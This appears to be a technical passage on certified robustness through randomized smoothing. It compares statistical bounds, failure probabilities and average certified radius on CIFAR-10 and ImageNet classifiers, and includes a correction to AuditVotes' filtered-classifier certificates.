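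A valid certificate must count the discarded copies in the total, which can push the top class's share below 1/2. But class A doesn't have to beat the discarded copies, because the filtered classifier never returns "discarded" as its answer. In the earlier example, 9% of all copies are kept and assigned to A. If the other 1% that are kept go to B, the two-bound radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) = 0.49σ. Using A's share of the kept votes, 0.9, would wrongly give 1.28σ.

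Khilji and colleagues applied this correction to the image model that the AuditVotes developers released, a 110-layer network with σ = 0.25 and a confidence threshold of 0.9. The released code divides by the number of kept copies. For each image, Khilji and colleagues drew 100 copies to select the class and 10,000 to compute the bounds, with α = 0.001. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection built to resemble CIFAR-10.

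Their procedure computes the upper bound on the rivals in two ways and keeps the lower one. A third of α goes to the lower bound for class A. Another third goes to separate upper bounds for the rivals, divided equally among them. The last third goes to a lower bound on the chance that a copy is either discarded or assigned to A, and subtracting that bound from 1 limits all the rivals at once. These are the shares of images assigned the correct class with a radius above 0.5:

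| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released code, dividing by kept copies | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Corrected, dividing by all copies | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| No filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The filter kept about half of the copies on CIFAR-10 and a third on CIFAR-10.1. Most of the drop from the first row to the second comes from using the correct denominator, and much less from how α is divided. On CIFAR-10, using only the separate bounds for the rival classes gave 31.37%, and using only the subtraction gave 32.21%, slightly more than the combination.

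Khilji and colleagues also searched for attacks, because a smaller certificate does not prove that the larger one was false. They chose 128 CIFAR-10.1 images without looking at the model's output, and 107 of these had a positive radius under the released calculation. For 12 of those 107, they found an altered image inside the claimed radius that the filtered classifier assigns to a different class. They confirmed each case with 250,000 fresh copies of both the original and the altered image, with a total error probability of at most 0.001 across all the tests. The sizes of the changes were 86% to 99% of a lower bound on the claimed radius. The search may have missed false radii for other images among the 128.

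They also tested nine confidence thresholds, including zero, which keeps every copy. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a threshold of zero gave the highest certified accuracy averaged over three radii, and the result held on the other 9,000 images. For this model, the filter therefore reduces certified robustness when the calculation is correct. A network trained for use with the filter might still benefit from it, and the finding does not apply to AuditVotes' certificates for graphs, which use a separate calculation.

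## How much does the choice of bound change certified radii?

The choice of bound hardly matters when 60% or 90% of an input's noisy copies agree, but it matters a great deal when nearly all of them do. The table shows the radius that each bound gives for the same votes, with n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and σ = 1. The column headings are the number of copies assigned to another class. The last row uses the raw share of votes, which gives no guarantee.

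| Bound | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | infinite | 3.54 | 2.291 | 1.265 | 0.241 |
| Randomized Clopper–Pearson, W = 0.5 | 3.84 | 3.50 | 2.290 | 1.265 | 0.241 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.81 | 3.49 | 2.290 | 1.265 | 0.241 |
| Chernoff | 3.81 | 3.46 | 2.283 | 1.262 | 0.238 |
| Wilson | 3.73 | 3.47 | 2.290 | 1.265 | 0.241 |
| Betting confidence sequence | 3.65 | 3.38 | 2.267 | 1.254 | 0.233 |
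| Empirical Bernstein | 3.57 | 3.35 | 2.277 | 1.260 | 0.237 |
| Hoeffding | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.147 | 1.249 | 0.238 |
| Raw share | infinite | 3.72 | 2.326 | 1.282 | 0.253 |

The Wald row and the Wilson row's entry in the last column are not valid certificates. The randomized row is valid only if the user draws W at random. The betting row uses the final count.

All the rows use the base classifier's outputs as votes, so that only the bound differs between them. The table does not predict the radii that soft smoothing would certify. Delattre and colleagues list Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein as the common bounds for soft smoothing.

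### Where the differences come from

Hoeffding's lower bound on the probability is about 0.0011 below Clopper–Pearson's when 40,000 of the 100,000 copies dissent (last column) and about 0.0058 below it when the count is unanimous (first column). The gap between the bounds therefore grows about fivefold, but the gap between the radii grows more than four hundredfold, from 0.003 to 1.29. Most of that growth comes from the radius formula, whose slope is 2.6 at p = 0.6 and above 3,000 near Clopper–Pearson's bound for a unanimous count.

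Empirical Bernstein gives a larger radius than betting when 1,000 votes go against the top class, but a smaller one when ten do. Chernoff gives a larger radius than Wilson when the vote is unanimous, but a smaller one with ten votes against. A comparison of bounds at one level of agreement may therefore not hold at another.

With fewer samples, the choice of bound starts to matter at moderate agreement too. These are the radii for n = 1,000:

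| Bound | All copies agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.46 | 1.11 |
| Chernoff | 2.46 | 1.09 |
| Wilson | 2.35 | 1.11 |
| Betting confidence sequence | 2.29 | 1.04 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.10 | 1.02 |
| Hoeffding | 1.57 | 1.00 |

At this sample size and 90% agreement, the gap between Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding is 0.11, about seven times as large as with 100,000 samples. Empirical Bernstein loses most of its advantage over Hoeffding because its second term is still large.

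### The same differences measured in samples

Noise samples are what certification costs, so another way to compare the bounds is to ask how many samples Clopper–Pearson would need for the same radius. The table gives that number for each bound at n = 100,000, assuming the share of votes stays the same:

| Bound used with 100,000 samples | All copies agree | 99% agree | 90% agree | 60% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
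| Chernoff | 100,000 | 70,000 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Wilson | 72,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Betting confidence sequence | 52,000 | 38,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 39,000 | 53,000 | 59,000 | 60,000 |
| Hoeffding | 1,172 | 4,000 | 26,000 | 67,000 |

Measured in wasted samples, most of the losses are not concentrated near unanimity. The Chernoff bound wastes about 30% of the samples at 60%, 90% and 99% agreement. Its margin at those levels is roughly √(2 ln(1/α)), or 3.72, standard errors, compared with about 3.09 for Clopper–Pearson. The number of samples needed scales with the square of the margin, and (3.09/3.72)² is about 0.69. The betting bound wastes over 60% of the samples at 60% agreement, more than it does at a unanimous count, but recovering them would raise the radius only from 0.233 to 0.241.

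The Hoeffding bound is the exception. In 2019, certifying an ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds. At that speed, 1,172 samples would take about 1.3 seconds.

### How much α matters

The failure probability has less influence than most of these choices. The table gives Clopper–Pearson radii for n = 100,000:

| Failure probability α | All copies agree | 99% agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
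| 0.01 | 3.91 | 2.299 | 1.269 |
| 0.001 | 3.81 | 2.290 | 1.265 |
| 0.0001 | 3.74 | 2.283 | 1.261 |

When the classifier returns the same class for every noisy sample, the bound depends on α only through ln(1/α), which rises from 6.9 to 9.2 when α falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. This tenfold cut in the allowed failure probability therefore shrinks the certified radius as much as losing a quarter of the samples would.

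Another way to compare the bounds is to find the failure probability at which Clopper–Pearson would give the same radius as each of the others. At a unanimous count, it would match the Wilson radius of 3.73 at one in 14,000 and the empirical Bernstein radius at one in 50 million. To match Hoeffding, α would have to be about 10⁻²⁵⁶. Using a loose bound at α = 0.001 therefore gives up as much radius as using Clopper–Pearson at a much smaller α, but the guarantee one can state is still only one in a thousand.

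Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of α on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy is "not very sensitive" to it. This is because α has little effect on the largest radius that can be certified, which at this noise level is 0.95 for α = 0.001, 0.98 for α = 0.01 and 0.93 for α = 0.0001. Voráček cites the same experiment when he calls the role of α "rather minor". He adds that α matters even less for certificates against the ℓ1 distance, which sums the absolute changes to all the numbers in the input. Those certificates commonly use uniform noise, and their radius stays finite as p approaches 1, so small errors in p there do not cause large errors in the radius.

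### What happens to certified-accuracy curves

Every bound in the tables rises with the count when most copies agree. Switching bounds therefore changes every image's radius but not the ranking of images by radius, so each point on the certified-accuracy curve moves horizontally and stays at the same height. For example, an image with a radius of 2.29 under Clopper–Pearson has a radius of 2.15 under Hoeffding, so certified accuracy at 2.15 under Hoeffding equals certified accuracy at 2.29 under Clopper–Pearson.

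This makes it possible to redraw a published curve without rerunning the network. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 1 had these certified accuracies under Clopper–Pearson, and the last column estimates what the same votes would have given under Hoeffding:

| Radius | Clopper–Pearson | Clopper–Pearson radius of the images that Hoeffding just certifies | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
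| 1.0 | 33% | 1.01 | about 33% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 2.09 | about 18% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 3.26 | below 12% |
| 3.0 | 12% | none | 0% |

The curves are nearly identical up to a radius of about 2. At 3.0, one curve shows an eighth of the images certified as robust and the other shows none, although the network and the votes are the same. Replacing Clopper–Pearson with Wilson would barely change the table, only moving the final drop from 3.81 to 3.73.

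At a given radius, sampling error lowers certified accuracy by the fraction of images whose p_A exceeds the required threshold by less than the bound's margin. Seferis and colleagues used this to estimate the loss from a finite sample. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across images, each 0.01 of probability contains 2% of the images. The normal approximation's margin is at most z/(2√n), so the loss of certified accuracy is at most about z/√n, or about one percentage point with 100,000 samples and ten with 1,000.

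On Cohen and colleagues' networks, the measured loss, averaged over radii, was smaller than this formula predicts. Seferis and colleagues caution that this may not hold for every model, because the assumption that p_A is evenly spread is a simplification. Their histograms show p_A concentrated near 1.

By the same reasoning, with an even spread and 100,000 samples, Hoeffding's constant margin of 0.0059 lowers certified accuracy by 1.2 percentage points at every radius below its ceiling. Clopper–Pearson lowers it by 1.0 point where the required probability is 0.6 and by 0.2 points where it is 0.99. These differences are small compared with Hoeffding's loss of all certified accuracy between radii of 2.52 and 3.81.

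A model loses more under Hoeffding's bound when more of its images get nearly unanimous votes, and newer training methods produce more such images. Sun and colleagues found that these methods give more CIFAR-10 images a p_A near 0 or near 1 than plain training with noise does. In an ImageNet comparison by Zhai and colleagues at σ = 1, a network trained on adversarial examples had a certified accuracy of 20% at a radius of 3.0, compared with 12% for Cohen and colleagues' network. Hoeffding's bound would reduce both accuracies to zero.

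### Why the average radius is more sensitive

The choice of bound barely changes certified accuracy at a moderate radius, but its effects at all radii add up in the average certified radius, which Zhai and colleagues note is the area under the certified-accuracy curve. An image counts as having radius zero in this average if the smoothed classifier misclassifies it or CERTIFY abstains.

For Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 1, the average certified radius was 0.863. A rough calculation from the published curve suggests that Hoeffding would reduce it by about 0.15, or a sixth. Nearly all of that loss comes from images with radii above 2.52, which make up at most 15% of the total. Wilson would reduce the average by no more than about 0.01. Using Clopper–Pearson on the same network, Seferis and colleagues reported averages of 0.875 with 10,000 samples and 0.189 with 25.

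Such changes can reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues give an example with two classes of equal size and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images, with unanimous votes, and wrong on the rest. The other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. Most people would call the second one more robust, but the average radius under Clopper–Pearson depends on the number of samples:

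| Noise samples | Always the same class | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the constant classifier always has the higher average.

Changing the bound can also reverse the ranking. With 1,000 samples, and with the other classifier giving the correct class 90% of the votes on every image, Clopper–Pearson gives the constant classifier an average radius of 1.23 and the other 1.11, while Hoeffding gives them 0.78 and 1.00. Hoeffding's ranking is more sensible here, but only because its loose margin happens to limit the radii on easy images, which the average overweights. With 100,000 samples, Hoeffding also puts the constant classifier slightly ahead, by 1.26 to 1.25.

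Sun and colleagues also reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 to see how much researchers rely on the average certified radius. Ten of them customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Average radii are comparable between papers only if the papers used the same bound, n and α.

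Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers report the distribution of p_A over the test images instead. If researchers also publish the vote counts, readers can compute the curve for any bound.

### How errors add up over a test set

Cohen and colleagues call a published certified accuracy "approximate", because some of the certificates behind it may be false.

Their correction works at one chosen radius r. Call a test image good if the smoothed classifier really does return the correct class everywhere within r, and bad otherwise. CERTIFY gives a bad image the correct class and a radius above r with probability at most α. Among m test images, there are therefore at most αm such false successes on average. Bernstein's inequality limits how far the actual number can exceed this average. If Y images pass, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true share of good images is at least

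[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α)

Here ρ is a second failure probability, for the statement about the whole test set. With α = ρ = 0.001, the correction has this effect:

| Test images | Published share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49% | 48.0% |
| 500 | 12% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 48.8% |

Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.25. The corrected and uncorrected curves almost overlapped, so they reported uncorrected figures elsewhere. With 500 images, the correction lowers certified accuracy by about one percentage point at every radius, which is a small change when certified accuracy is 49% but almost a tenth of the total when it is 12%.

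A direct binomial calculation gives a slightly smaller deduction. The number of false successes is no more likely to exceed any given value than a binomial count with m trials and success probability α. With 99.9% confidence, there are at most four false successes among 500 images and at most 21 among 10,000. Subtracting four of the 500 images lowers 49% to 48.2%.

Both calculations require independent noise for each image. If a user adds the same 100,000 noise patterns to every image to save time, the average number of errors stays the same, but the errors can occur together, so neither calculation is valid.

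The deduction depends on α and not on the bound, so it is the same for Hoeffding's bound as for Clopper–Pearson, even though Hoeffding's actual error rate is far lower.

In practice, false successes at a fixed radius should be much rarer than α suggests, because only images with p_A just below the required probability have a realistic chance of passing by luck. For example, r = 1 requires p_A above 0.841. If p_A is again spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a normal approximation gives an expected 0.006 false successes among 10,000 images with 100,000 samples each, compared with the limit of ten set by α = 0.001. The limit is closer to the actual error rate for the individual radii that CERTIFY returns. CERTIFY returns the largest radius the bound allows for the observed votes, so when p_A is not close to 1, almost one in a thousand of these radii is larger than the true p_A justifies, though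 usually by very little.

Some users need every certificate in a batch to be true. At α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate among 500 independent runs can be as high as 39%. Dividing α by the number of images keeps that chance to at most 0.001, by the union bound, even if the runs are not independent. For 10,000 images, each certificate is then computed at α = 10⁻⁷. With Clopper–Pearson, this lowers the ceiling from 3.81 to 3.60 and the radius at 99% agreement from 2.29 to 2.27. The corrected ceiling is still higher than the 3.57 that empirical Bernstein gives for a single image at α = 0.001.
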